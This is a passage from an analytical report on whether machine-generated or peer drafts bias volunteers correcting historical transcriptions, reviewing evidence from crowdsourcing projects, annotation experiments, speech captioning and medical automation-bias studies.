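The two groups also differed, because Zooniverse gave the solo version to everyone who hadn't logged in. Casual visitors probably have less practice with old handwriting than people with accounts, which would make working alone look worse than it is. Blickhan and colleagues don't report how much of the solo text these visitors typed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

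### Copies that count as votes

Both versions treated a line as complete when its consensus score reached three. The score is the number of volunteers who agreed on each word, averaged over the line. In the solo version, a score of three meant that about three people had independently read the same words from the image. In the shared version, a line could also score three if one person read it and two others accepted that reading.

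As an invented example, suppose volunteers misread a difficult word 10% of the time, always in the same way. Three people working independently will all get it wrong 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose the second and third volunteers can see the first one's reading, and each accepts a wrong reading half the time. All three then agree on the error 2.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 25 times as often. A consensus score is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy when volunteers can copy each other.

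Blickhan and colleagues recommend using low scores to find lines that need expert review. This catches lines on which people disagree but misses errors that everyone has copied, because lines with those errors get high scores.

Counting copies as votes probably also explains much of the difference in speed. By 22 October 2018 the shared group had finished all its letters, while the solo group was less than half done. Yet by the start of September the logged-in volunteers in the shared group had completed only 31% more lines (245,038 against 186,789), but their lines reached three votes sooner. A project that accepts a page after one person has typed it and another has checked it shouldn't expect to go twice as fast.

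### What an 81% acceptance rate can mean

During the experiment, volunteers in the shared group opened the menu of earlier readings 110,734 times. In 89,730 cases, or 81%, they submitted an earlier reading without editing it. Blickhan and colleagues take this as a sign that volunteers transcribe well on their own, so the next person seldom needs to change anything. The figure could also be high because volunteers accept whatever they see.

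An acceptance rate can't separate these explanations unless it is split by whether the reading was right. Here are two imaginary groups who each open 1,000 earlier readings, of which 800 are correct:

| Earlier readings | Accepted by group A | Accepted by group B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 correct | 790 | 650 |
| 200 wrong | 20 | 160 |
| All 1,000 | 810 | 810 |

Both groups accept 81% of the machine's readings. Group A accepts 20 of the 200 wrong readings, a miss rate of 10%. Group B accepts 160 of them, a miss rate of 80%, and also changes 150 readings that were already correct. Group B's volunteers might be making needless changes to punctuation while paying too little attention to the words.

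A high miss rate doesn't prove that the earlier reading influenced anyone, because some words mislead almost everybody. If 60% of people working from the image alone would read Boole's "wet" as "well", then a group shown "well" in which 60% accept it has made no more errors than it would have made unaided. The influence of the earlier reading is the difference between how often people accept an error they are shown and how often they make the same error from the image alone.

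The Anti-Slavery Manuscripts experiment almost provided the data needed for this calculation. Solo volunteers had read the same lines unaided, and there was a gold standard for 19 pages. But the published acceptance figures cover the whole project and don't separate right readings from wrong ones.

Session times give a rough estimate of how long volunteers spent on each line they accepted without typing. Logged-in solo volunteers had 5,532 sessions averaging about 31.5 minutes, and the shared group had 6,015 averaging about 35 minutes. This works out to 64 completed lines an hour for the solo group and 70 for the shared group, only 9% more, even though the shared group accepted over a third of its lines without typing anything. If a typed line took both groups about 56 seconds, an accepted line took about 43.

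That is plenty of time to compare a line with the image, so the volunteers don't seem to have rushed through the letters. But session time includes everything else people do on the site, so a volunteer could accept a line in two seconds and then spend a minute reading the rest of the letter.

People also seem to have asked fewer questions when they could see earlier readings. Solo volunteers went to the project's discussion forum after 14% of their submissions, compared with 8% in the shared group. Blickhan and colleagues suggest that people working alone wanted confirmation, which the others got from the transcriptions they could see. This saves time if the earlier reading is right, but a volunteer who doubts a wrong reading may accept it instead of asking on the forum, where someone could have corrected it.

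The project hoped that volunteers would skip any line they couldn't read, so the earlier readings came mostly from lines that somebody felt able to attempt. A machine draft also covers lines that a sensible person would have left blank, and the 81% acceptance rate is little guide to what volunteers would do with the machine's readings of those lines.

### Reviewing one transcription or reconciling two

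FamilySearch tested peer review, in which one volunteer types a record and another checks it, on forms with separate fields for names, dates and places. *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing* (Hansen, Schone and colleagues, 2013) compared it with FamilySearch's established method, the double typing described earlier, in which an arbitrator settles differences between two independent versions. Peer review took significantly less of the volunteers' time but was less accurate for certain fields.

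Reviewing should nearly always take less time than independent typing, because checking a word is normally quicker than typing it. As before, let T be the time it takes to read and type a word, C the time to check it and F the time to fix it. If the first typist gets a share e of the words wrong, typing and then reviewing takes T + C + eF per word, or slightly less if the reviewer misses some errors. Independent typing takes 2T per word, plus the arbitrator's time for the words on which the two typists differ.

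For accuracy, what matters is how errors survive. Two typists let an error through if they both make it, because the software then finds no difference to send to the arbitrator. A reviewer lets one through by not noticing it. Let s be the chance that a second typist independently repeats the first one's error, and let m be the reviewer's miss rate. Ignoring mistakes by the arbitrator and false corrections by the reviewer:

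- Errors left after independent typing: e × s
- Errors left after review: e × m

If the first typist gets 5% of the words wrong and a second typist, working independently, repeats one in ten of those errors, 0.5% of the words remain wrong. To match that, a reviewer has to catch nine out of ten errors.

This may be why the better method depends on the field. If a typist enters 1878 instead of 1873, a second typist is unlikely to make the same mistake, but a reviewer can easily miss it because both years are plausible. Independent typing should therefore work clearly better for dates and numbers. But if an unusual surname begins with a capital that looks like a different letter, both typists may misread it the same way, so typing it twice helps much less.

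Correcting a machine draft is peer review in which software produces the first transcription. This saves more of the volunteers' time because none of them has to type the first version. The accuracy still depends on m, but Hansen and colleagues measured review of human transcriptions. Reviewers might catch more of a machine's errors if those errors look strange, or fewer if they fit the sentence.

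FamilySearch now uses volunteer reviewers, and sends a batch to another reviewer if the first reviewer changes more than 20% of it. This safeguard is sensible if the original typist was careless, but it doesn't catch a careless reviewer, who changes too little to trigger it.

### Volunteers correcting a machine

Zooniverse later replaced the first volunteer with a machine. Zooniverse (2020) announced a grant to train a handwriting recogniser on tens of thousands of pages that volunteers had transcribed for the Anti-Slavery Manuscripts. Volunteers would then correct its output with tools developed for the shared version.

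In the project that followed, Zooniverse's *Human-Machine Collaborative Transcription*, the recogniser marked the lines on each page and supplied a first reading. Other volunteers had already transcribed the pages, so the team could score the results. Zooniverse told participants that it would compare their corrected text with gold-standard transcriptions to see whether starting from a machine's reading affected quality.

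This was a chance to answer the question directly, but Zooniverse's later account of the project gives no error rate for the corrected text. It describes two outcomes, a better understanding of how good the machine's transcriptions were and feedback from the people who tested the system. The team may have the comparison in its files, but a project manager can't judge the quality of the volunteers' corrections from that account.

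Zooniverse reports that its recognisers often put the lines of text in the wrong place, because handwriting runs at odd angles and page layouts vary. Volunteers had to correct the lines as well as the words, although the team knew from its forums that people much prefer transcribing to drawing. Since 2024 Zooniverse has been collecting better data on line positions before returning to the text. Volunteers who have had to fix the lines have less patience for checking words, so a trial with badly placed lines could make correcting a machine's transcription look worse than it would if the lines were accurate.

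*The Material Culture of Wills*, a project based at the University of Exeter, has had volunteers correct machine transcriptions on a much larger scale. From October 2024 to October 2025, they checked and corrected lines that HTR software had transcribed from 25,000 English wills (Vine, 2025, *Project Progress Update December 2025*). According to the project's Zooniverse page, reading and processing one will by hand takes an estimated 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, all 25,000 would have taken 12,500 to 25,000 hours.

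In Zooniverse's *The Material Culture of Wills*, volunteers saw an image of the handwriting on the left and an editable machine reading on the right. They could also transcribe lines from scratch, working on the same kind of document. Comparing the two tasks would be misleading because volunteers chose which to do. Those who enjoy deciphering difficult handwriting might choose to transcribe from scratch, while those with only a few minutes might prefer to check the machine's reading.

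The lines people checked weren't typical either. The wills contain about two million lines, too many to check individually, so the team used automatic checks to find ones that needed a closer look. Transkribus' *Material Culture of Wills*, the summary of a conference talk, describes how the project sent volunteers to the places where the machine had done worst. That was a good use of their time, but the share of lines they changed would overstate how often the machine was wrong. The team could have compared the two tasks fairly by sending a random sample of lines to both and assigning the volunteers at random.

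A small incident at the Library of Virginia shows what can happen when nobody compares machine text with the page. A volunteer had been reading typed US Army discharge records from the Second World War aloud to dictation software and submitting the result. Staff worked this out from errors they found while reviewing volunteers' transcriptions. "Corps" had become "corpse", "enemy" was consistently "anime", and a record about the condition of telephone poles referred to "Poles", with a capital.

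The volunteer had looked at the documents to read them aloud, but evidently hadn't checked the software's transcription of their words. The records were typed in plain English, so comparing the text with the image took no skill in reading old handwriting. One person's mistakes can't show how common this is, but "army signal corpse" shows that even an implausible reading can get past a volunteer.

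### Drafts compared with blank pages

To find out whether drafts help, researchers can give some volunteers a machine draft and others a blank page, then score both sets of transcriptions. In March 2024 the University of Maryland's Center for Archival Futures and the State Library of New South Wales were testing FromThePage's AI features. According to Bastida, they were comparing compulsory drafts with optional ones, and raw machine text with the version that has emoji in place of doubtful words. They also wanted to know whether the emoji should replace a single character or the whole word.

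FromThePage hoped to judge the results by how much volunteers enjoyed the work, how engaged they were, how much they transcribed and how accurately. The first results came from the honours students described earlier and covered only their preferences. They liked the optional draft but weren't very happy with the emoji. That is awkward because the emoji was meant to make them look at the image, and a feature that does this may well be less pleasant to use than clean text.

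No accuracy results from these tests appear to be public. In August 2026 Brumfield wrote that FromThePage was running a few experiments on keeping reviewers from becoming tired and disengaged, but he gave no results. *REE-HDSC* (2024), which describes a project on civil records from Suriname and Curaçao, lists the volunteers' response to machine-read text as unknown and recommends experiments to find out.

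No published trial seems to compare how accurately archive volunteers transcribe handwriting when they correct a full machine draft with how accurately they do so from a blank page. Leiva's experiment is the closest substitute, but it tested thirteen university colleagues on only two pages, with a draft that updated automatically.

Other kinds of material provide some evidence on how people feel about correcting. *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala* (2023) describes a small test in which eight people typed some texts in Kwak'wala, an Indigenous language of British Columbia, from scratch and corrected the output of optical character recognition for others. All eight thought correcting was faster, and seven preferred it. The other preferred typing because looking for things to edit was difficult.

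One of the seven made a good argument for drafts, saying that with the easy letters already typed, they could put more effort into getting the characters right. A draft might therefore improve accuracy by saving people's attention for the difficult parts. But people need to know which parts are difficult, and the participant who disliked searching for errors evidently found that hard. People may also feel faster with a draft without being faster. Leiva's participants typed far less with the interactive system but saved hardly any time.

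People who correct machine text usually improve it, though not always by much. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports a test in which groups of editors reduced the word error rate of live speech captions from 9.3% to 6.2%. This is weak evidence about handwriting, because a volunteer reviewing a letter can look at a word for as long as they like.

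A manager also needs to know how accurate volunteers are without a draft, but there is little evidence on this. *Unlocking the Archives* (2024) found only one study of human error rates in transcribing historical documents. That study used early modern Italian manuscripts in an uncommon script, and between 35% and 43% of the words were wrong, depending on how the researchers counted. People copying medical records, which is a different job, get about 10% wrong.

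On the four Anti-Slavery Manuscripts pages where the solo group did better, between 2.3% and 13.7% of the characters in its merged text were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got 1.67% of characters wrong on the English records that Humphries tested. The pages were different, and the merging software may have introduced some of the errors attributed to the volunteers, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model or the volunteers read better. But they make it plausible that a current model reads an ordinary English letter more accurately than an average volunteer does.

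If the machine makes fewer errors than the volunteer, being influenced by it could still improve the text. Suppose a volunteer working alone gets 9% of the words wrong and the machine gets 4% wrong. A volunteer who accepts the whole draft without looking is as biased as possible and contributes nothing, but the page has less than half as many wrong words as their own careful reading would have produced. In a trial that measured only the finished text, this would look like a success for correcting drafts.

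The trial must also score the uncorrected draft to show what the volunteers added. If 4% of the words were wrong in the draft and 3.5% are wrong after correction, the volunteers have removed an eighth of the errors, and the manager can decide whether that was worth their time.

Blank-page groups have become harder to set up since Zooniverse ran its experiment. FromThePage warns that volunteers can now submit text from a general AI model as their own work, and that archivists may not notice because it reads so well. If some of the blank-page group do this, their transcriptions will contain machine errors too, and the two groups will look more alike than they should. Running the trial in a reading room or at a supervised transcription event would largely avoid the problem, but the people who attend may not be typical of volunteers who work at home.

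## Controlled evidence that a suggestion sways the person correcting it

Archives lack controlled comparisons, but researchers in other fields have run them. They gave people machine-made speech transcripts, data labels, sentence diagrams or readings of medical scans, and counted how many of the known errors people left in. Nobody in these experiments was correcting transcriptions of handwriting, so the results apply only partly here. Researchers repeatedly found that reviewers often keep mistakes specific to the machine whose work they are shown, and that their finished work is often at least as good as what they would have produced alone.

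### Captions corrected against the clock

The caption test mentioned earlier put people under severe time pressure. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, 60 people, mostly computer science students, worked in groups of three to correct a speech recogniser's transcript of a German science video. The words appeared on screen as the narrator spoke them, at about 135 a minute, and nobody could pause or rewind. On average, the groups reduced the share of wrong words from 9.3% to 6.2%, removing a third of the errors. The best of the twenty groups reached 5.2% and the worst 7.4%.

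The video has 1,381 words, so the transcript began with about 128 errors, and three people working for ten minutes only reduced that to about 86. Fifteen participants mentioned trouble following the video again after making a correction, so fixing one error probably made them miss the next. Delaying the sound by 10 or 20 seconds for some of them, or giving them separate stretches of text, made no significant difference.

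Volunteers correcting a letter have no such deadline and should miss far fewer than two thirds of the errors. The experiment also had no group working without the transcript (few students can type 135 words a minute). It therefore measures how many errors people leave under pressure, but not whether the transcript misled them.

People can leave just as many errors when they don't have to keep up with a video. *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021) describes a trained transcriber correcting short clips of Portuguese, which wasn't his native language. He reduced the character error rate from 27% to 17%, again removing little more than a third of the errors. He probably couldn't make out some of the words at all, like a volunteer reading difficult handwriting.

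You can't tell much about how good a reviewer's changes are by counting them. In *Transcribing Against Time* (2017), twelve people each had 20 minutes to correct speech transcripts. Some changed more than twice as much text as others, but the amount they changed was only weakly correlated (0.35) with how often their changes were improvements.

### Labels suggested by a language model

To find out whether a suggestion changes people's answers, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't see it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included one in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, for which they paid 410 people online to label passages from community conversations. The main set was 200 passages about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labeled each passage, choosing from the same 20 themes. Some people saw only the passage. Others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI language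 model, as a line of text, as the same line marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted choices already filled in on the form.

The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided and on 38% when the form was already filled in. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions. They also took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per passage against 54 for the unaided group, though they spent some of that time on an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

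Labelling the suggestions as AI-generated made no notable difference to how helpful people found them, and the overlap was high with or without the label. That is discouraging for projects that rely on a label to make volunteers cautious. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a similar medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. If the same holds for transcription, the Anti-Slavery Manuscripts experiment, in which volunteers saw one another's readings, is a better guide to machine drafts than it might seem.

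Themes are partly a matter of opinion, so the people who adopted GPT-4's labels weren't necessarily wrong. A handwritten word, however, has a correct reading, and clear handwriting should limit a suggestion's influence. Where the writing is barely legible and several readings seem possible, the effect is probably closest to what Schroeder and colleagues found.

The experiment also shows how a small influence on each decision adds up. The majority of people working without suggestions found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four passages, while people who had seen the suggestions found it in 19. A historian who counts words across thousands of corrected pages could be misled in the same way if a machine regularly produces one word in place of another and reviewers regularly leave it uncorrected.

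### Planted errors in printed tables

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known right answers. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves, without an AI, and made some of them wrong on purpose. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

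| Planted error | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong row or column | 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The top row matters most for transcription. The numbers were in clear print, so anyone who compared the figure with the right cell could see the mistake, but 18% of these errors still got through. The second row resembles a machine draft that puts a real entry in the wrong column of an account book. The third depends on specialist knowledge and is perhaps closest to an old abbreviation that the volunteer doesn't know how to expand.

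Nobody checked the tables without a suggested figure, so the miss rates include errors that people would have made anyway. This matters little for misprinted digits but a great deal for the definitions. In one table, only someone who knew the accounting rules could tell that the figure was correct, and just 21% of people accepted it.

Beck and colleagues also varied three conditions. The first three figures were all right for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no difference to how people treated the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either. People who had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, though their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Volunteers correcting handwriting always have this extra work, and theirs is harder because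 they have to decipher a word before they can replace it.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI and automation a week before the task. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of the errors, and the sceptics were more accurate even though they also rejected more correct figures.

### Keeping one program's mistakes

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) gave people drafts from two equally good programs that made different mistakes, to separate the influence of a draft from the difficulty of the material.

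The task was to diagram sentences by recording each word's part of speech, which other word it depends on, and how. Five students with months of practice took turns on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student made a diagram from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third reviewed a draft by a program called Turbo, and a fourth reviewed one by a program called RBG. The reviewers didn't know where a draft came from, and they had to explicitly approve or change what it recorded for each word.

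Berzak and colleagues then scored both programs against each of the three reviewed versions. The figures are the percentage of words whose link and label both matched:

| Version used as the correct answer | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed human draft | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Reviewed Turbo draft | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Reviewed RBG draft | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Turbo scored seven points higher when the answers came from its own draft, and RBG scored six points higher when they came from its own. If the reviewers had judged every word independently, each program would have scored about the same in all three rows. All three versions cover the same sentences, so difficult sentences can't explain the gains. The draft changed what trained people considered correct, even though they had to mark every word.

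The fifth student judged which versions were better without knowing their origin. Where a reviewer had approved something that only one program proposed, the student preferred the human-based version in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the program and the kind of information. Where both programs had proposed the same thing, the student preferred the human-based version in only 52% to 58% of cases, which is close to chance. Following a program's suggestion therefore made the result worse mainly when the other program had not proposed the same thing.

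An archive could copy this design by giving half its volunteers a draft from one HTR program and the rest a draft from another of similar accuracy. If an error survives mainly among volunteers who were shown it, the draft must be part of the cause. The effect would probably be smaller than in sentence diagrams, which require people to apply a long set of rules as well as look at the text.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found no such damage in a similar task. Four people diagrammed Czech sentences, half from scratch and half by correcting drafts from a program that had scored about 91% on similar text. They got 95.0% of the words right with the drafts and 94.5% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. The program was much more accurate than those in Berzak and colleagues'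 experiment, and it had learned from the same kind of Czech annotation, so its drafts contained fewer errors that could mislead people.

However, people agreed with each other more often when they started from a Czech draft, although they weren't measurably more accurate. If agreement rises while accuracy stays the same, people must be making the same errors more often.

### Skill, stakes and warnings

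Medical experiments show that expertise only partly protects people against wrong suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises another experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

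Expert readers may also have less to gain. The same paper cites a study of computer-aided detection in which the aid raised the weakest readers' detection rate by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six strongest by 14.5 points. If volunteers respond similarly, a compulsory draft could help newcomers while making a project's best palaeographers (readers of old handwriting) less accurate, and the average error rate might not change.

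A lung pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had a much more reassuring result. Pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI, in random order, and were more accurate with it. They adopted a harmful AI error in only 12 cases, or 0.2% of all observations. Because the AI was presumably right in most observations, the share of its errors that pathologists adopted must be higher than 0.2%.

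People also reject good suggestions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that hides the AI's prediction when it is likely to be wrong. On cases where the prediction was accurate, clinicians chose the right treatment 76% of the time alone, 81% with ordinary AI and 83% with the selective system, while the AI alone scored 91%. Hiding the doubtful predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones overall, but it also made clinicians overlook more cases that needed attention, so withholding a prediction can sway people too.

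*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid workers on tasks they had no stake in, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job. Volunteers have chosen their task and usually care about it, which should make them less prone to the bias. However, Dratsch's radiologists were badly misled even though they were experts doing something close to their real job.

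### Four reasons an error survives

A volunteer might leave "well" in the draft where Boole wrote "wet" for at least four reasons:

| Reason | What the volunteer did | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the wording | Looked at the strokes and saw "well" in them | People who examined the word closely still miss the error, but people who write down their own reading first don't |
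| Less looking at the image | Read the draft and checked only what seemed odd | People miss errors even where the handwriting is perfectly clear, and miss fewer if they have to retype every word |
| Lapse because errors are rare | Meant to check, but lost concentration after hundreds of correct words | People miss the same error more often in a clean draft than in a poor one, whatever they believe about the software |
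| Reasonable trust | Thought it might be "wet", but deferred to a reader that is usually right | People miss fewer errors after learning that the software is bad at this hand |

The last of these can look exactly like bias. Take the earlier example of a volunteer who gets 9% of words wrong alone and a machine that gets 4% wrong, and assume their errors are independent. The volunteer is right and the machine wrong on 3.6% of words (0.91 × 0.04). The machine is right and the volunteer wrong on 8.6% (0.96 × 0.09). So when they disagree and one of them is right, it is the machine about 70% of the time:

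8.6 / (8.6 + 3.6) ≈ 0.70

This volunteer would therefore do well by always accepting the machine's reading, despite a miss rate of 100%. They could do even better by using their own reading where the strokes are clear and the machine's where they aren't. A high miss rate can reflect good judgment only on illegible words.

Lapses and trust are the hardest to separate, because both should increase as the draft gets better. A project could give everyone the same draft but tell half of them that the software often misreads this writer's handwriting. This should reduce trust, but it won't do much to help somebody whose attention wanders after an hour. To separate anchoring from looking less closely at the handwriting, a project could record whether people zoomed in on the word, or use an eye tracker.

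The experiments so far fit some of these reasons better than others. Of the misprinted digits that Beck and colleagues planted, 18% went uncorrected, most likely because some people didn't compare the figure with the table carefully. Unclear evidence and rare errors can't explain the misses, because the digits were legible and more than half of the figures were wrong. Participants spent as long on wrong figures as on right ones, about 55 seconds, which suggests that many never noticed anything to investigate.

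Berzak's reviewers had to mark every word, so they can't have skipped any by accident, though they could have approved some without much thought. They tended to accept what both programs proposed, which did little harm and resembles reasonable trust. Accepting one program's odd choices looks more like anchoring. If anchoring is the problem, reviewers need an alternative to the first answer, so *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) shows them two conflicting readings instead of one. Another remedy is to collect the human's answer before showing the machine's and then combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent answers this way is more accurate than giving people AI advice.

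None of these experiments tested drafts with very few errors. The captions had one wrong word in 11, and Beck's participants saw a wrong figure more often than a right one. Gemini 3 Pro got about one word in 75 wrong on Humphries's English records, not counting errors in capitals and punctuation. Lapses could be the main reason errors survive in drafts that good, but there is almost no evidence here on how common lapses are.

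### When people beat both the machine and their own unaided work

The best evidence in favour of drafts also comes from speech. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, in *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, had nine people transcribe 461 short segments of English talks, none longer than 15 words. The participants ranged from skilled transcribers to online workers. For each segment they used one of four screens, in rotation. These are the average word error rates, estimated with a statistical model that allows for differences between people and segments:

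| Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Speech recogniser alone | 17.6% |
| Typing from scratch | 21.2% |
| Correcting the machine's text | 13.1% |
| Correcting it, with doubtful words in red | 13.4% |
| Retyping everything, with the machine's text in view and doubtful words in red | 14.4% |

People correcting the machine's text were more accurate than the machine, and both more accurate and about twice as fast as when they typed from scratch. The gains in accuracy are possible because the person and the machine tend to fail on different words, so the draft supplies words the person couldn't make out and the person fixes some of the machine's errors.

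The online workers, who did worse than the machine when they typed from scratch, improved the most, but several of the best transcribers improved too. This fits the Valencia experiment with handwriting, in which the machine's text seemed mostly to help people who were struggling.

Even here, the draft had some influence. People left more errors in segments where the machine had made more, whichever screen they used. That is partly because speech that is hard for software is also hard for people. But the increase was steepest when they edited the machine's text and weakest when they typed from scratch, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The increase for retyping was in between, and retyping gave the best results once the machine had more than about 20% to 30% of the words wrong. Having to type each word apparently made people check it, which suggests that part of the problem was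 that people checked the source less, which here meant listening less.

*The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016) reports a similar limit for speed: online workers finished sooner with a machine transcript only if fewer than about 30% of its words were wrong. It adds that people may not realise when a draft is too poor to be worth correcting. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) estimates that working from even flawless machine transcripts of whole speeches would be only about 4% faster than the parliament's manual process, because reading a transcript through takes far longer than fixing its errors.

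Labelling experiments support the same conclusion. *GiesKaNe* (2025), which reviews several of them, cites one where machine suggestions that were at least 70% accurate made people 25% to 35% faster and 5% to 7% more accurate. In another, on Old East Slavic texts, drafts saved inexperienced people 15% to 32% of their time and experienced people 6% to 17%, with no difference in accuracy.

The test closest to handwriting is the Kwak'wala one described earlier, which used images of printed pages. *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala* reports that correcting a draft instead of typing from scratch cut the average time per page from 62 minutes to 28, and that the character error rates didn't differ significantly. The reference text came from the most experienced participant, who had corrected drafts of some pages herself, so a machine error that she and the others missed would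 count as correct. But almost every transcription, including those typed from scratch, matched hers to within 1% of characters, so there can't have been many such errors.

Most of these participants didn't know Kwak'wala, which may have protected them from being misled by a wrong word that made sense in its sentence. They had to compare the draft with the image character by character. A volunteer correcting English correspondence can follow the draft without looking at the image, and may be misled more easily as a result.

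It also helps if people can refuse a suggestion. Li, Guilmet and colleagues (2025), in *Say it or AI it*, had 16 people wearing virtual reality headsets repair sentences that speech recognition had garbled. When a sentence had several errors, people who could only ask a language model for a correction ended with 41% of the words wrong, compared with 17% for those who could only speak the words again and 12% for those who could choose between the two. The model guessed from context because it was given the garbled sentence but not the recording. The participants had marked the faulty words before asking for help, much as a volunteer does when requesting a word suggestion. The experiment supports giving people a choice once they have noticed an error, but it didn't test whether they would notice one.

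In the speech and Kwak'wala experiments, at least one word in six of the drafts was wrong, so people had good reason to expect errors. The best drafts of English letters now have too few errors to give reviewers that reason. The successes in those experiments are therefore a better guide to how people will correct a mediocre draft of difficult handwriting than a nearly perfect draft of easy handwriting.

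## Machine errors that reviewers are likely to miss

An error rate counts the mistakes in a draft without showing how hard they are to find. Bastida illustrates this with the name "Renée". A program that reads it as "Renee" and one that reads it as "8enée" both get one character in five wrong. Everybody would notice the 8, but "Renee" is also a name, so a reviewer will catch the missing accent only by comparing the word with the page.

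Whole sentences also differ in how easily readers can correct them. *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* gives the invented example "the hardest problem in digtial humaities has finolly beeen sol ved". Half the words are wrong, but any English reader could fix them all without seeing an original. In a letter about bills that a president had rejected, Gemini 3 Pro read "Vetos" as "Votes". Only one word was wrong, but according to *Gemini as Transcriber?* it drastically changed the meaning of the sentence.

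Machine errors that form real words can be harder to correct. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini correct two machine transcriptions of medieval court rolls from the text alone. Their main recogniser got 17.8% of words wrong, and Gemini cut this to 11.9%, a net reduction of a third. The second recogniser, which guesses more, got 16.3% wrong, and Gemini cut this only to 14.9%, a net reduction of less than a tenth. The second recogniser often produces a real Latin word that has nothing to do with the case, so its text contains fewer signs of a mistake.

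A volunteer who reads a draft for sense and seldom looks at the image is in much the same position as Gemini was. The difference between the two drafts should matter less to volunteers who compare every word with the handwriting, because they have far more evidence.

### What gives each kind of error away

All the examples in this table are real except the date.

| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it |
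|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | "Emaneepate oellaves" for "Emancipate our Slaves" | Reading the draft |
| Wrong but real word | "Votes" for "Vetos" | Knowing the subject, or checking the word in the image |
| Plausible name | "Grome" for "Brome" | Checking the image, or finding the person in another record |
| Wrong date or amount | 1766 for 1765 | Checking the image, or a sequence or sum that doesn't work |
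| Modernised spelling | "Moose" for "Mooss" | Checking the image letter by letter |
| Completed abbreviation | "producunt" for "p'ducit" | Comparing the full word with the strokes actually on the page |
| Skipped words or lines | "totius" missing from a legal formula | Going through the image and looking for each word in the draft |
| Invented text | A letter about coded messages, for a blank page | Looking for the text in the image and not finding it |

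The nonsense in the first row comes from *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Transcribe Historic Documents?* (Brumfield, 2024), which reports how two programs transcribed a draft from Virginia's Revolutionary Conventions. The draft accuses the royal governor, Lord Dunmore, of threatening to free the colonists' slaves and destroy the country. The page is full of crossings-out and insertions, and Transkribus produced a jumble. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, produced readable English, but it changed "destroy" to "devour" and left out any mention of slavery, emancipation or Dunmore. A historian searching for those words would have found neither version. A reviewer who saw "oellaves" would go back to the image, but would have no reason to do so after reading the fluent version.

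Programs have improved a great deal since 2024, but they still modernise spelling. In his latest test, Humphries found 33 errors that three current models all made in the same way, and about a third were corrected spellings such as "Moose". Instructions don't reliably prevent this. *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025) describes a model that replaced "papistisch" (papal) with "päbstlich" in an old printed dictionary, even though its instructions were to keep historical forms.

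A misspelling that survives in the draft doesn't prove that the software copies faithfully. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested models on 175 pages of microfilmed, mostly typewritten documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship. One model corrected the typist's misspelling "avejas" but kept another, "permamentes". Some models also make a text more archaic than the original. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports that models reading eighteenth-century Russian print added archaic marks that the typeface of the time didn't have.

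Reviewers may be especially bad at catching modernised spellings because people also modernise spellings when they transcribe. Brumfield (2021), in *Classifying the Mistakes We Make When We Transcribe*, applies a scholar's classification of ancient scribes' errors to modern volunteers. People hold the words in memory between reading and typing them, and can change the spelling to the one they would use themselves. If the machine has changed "Mooss" to "Moose", a volunteer who makes the same change in their head will see nothing to correct. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

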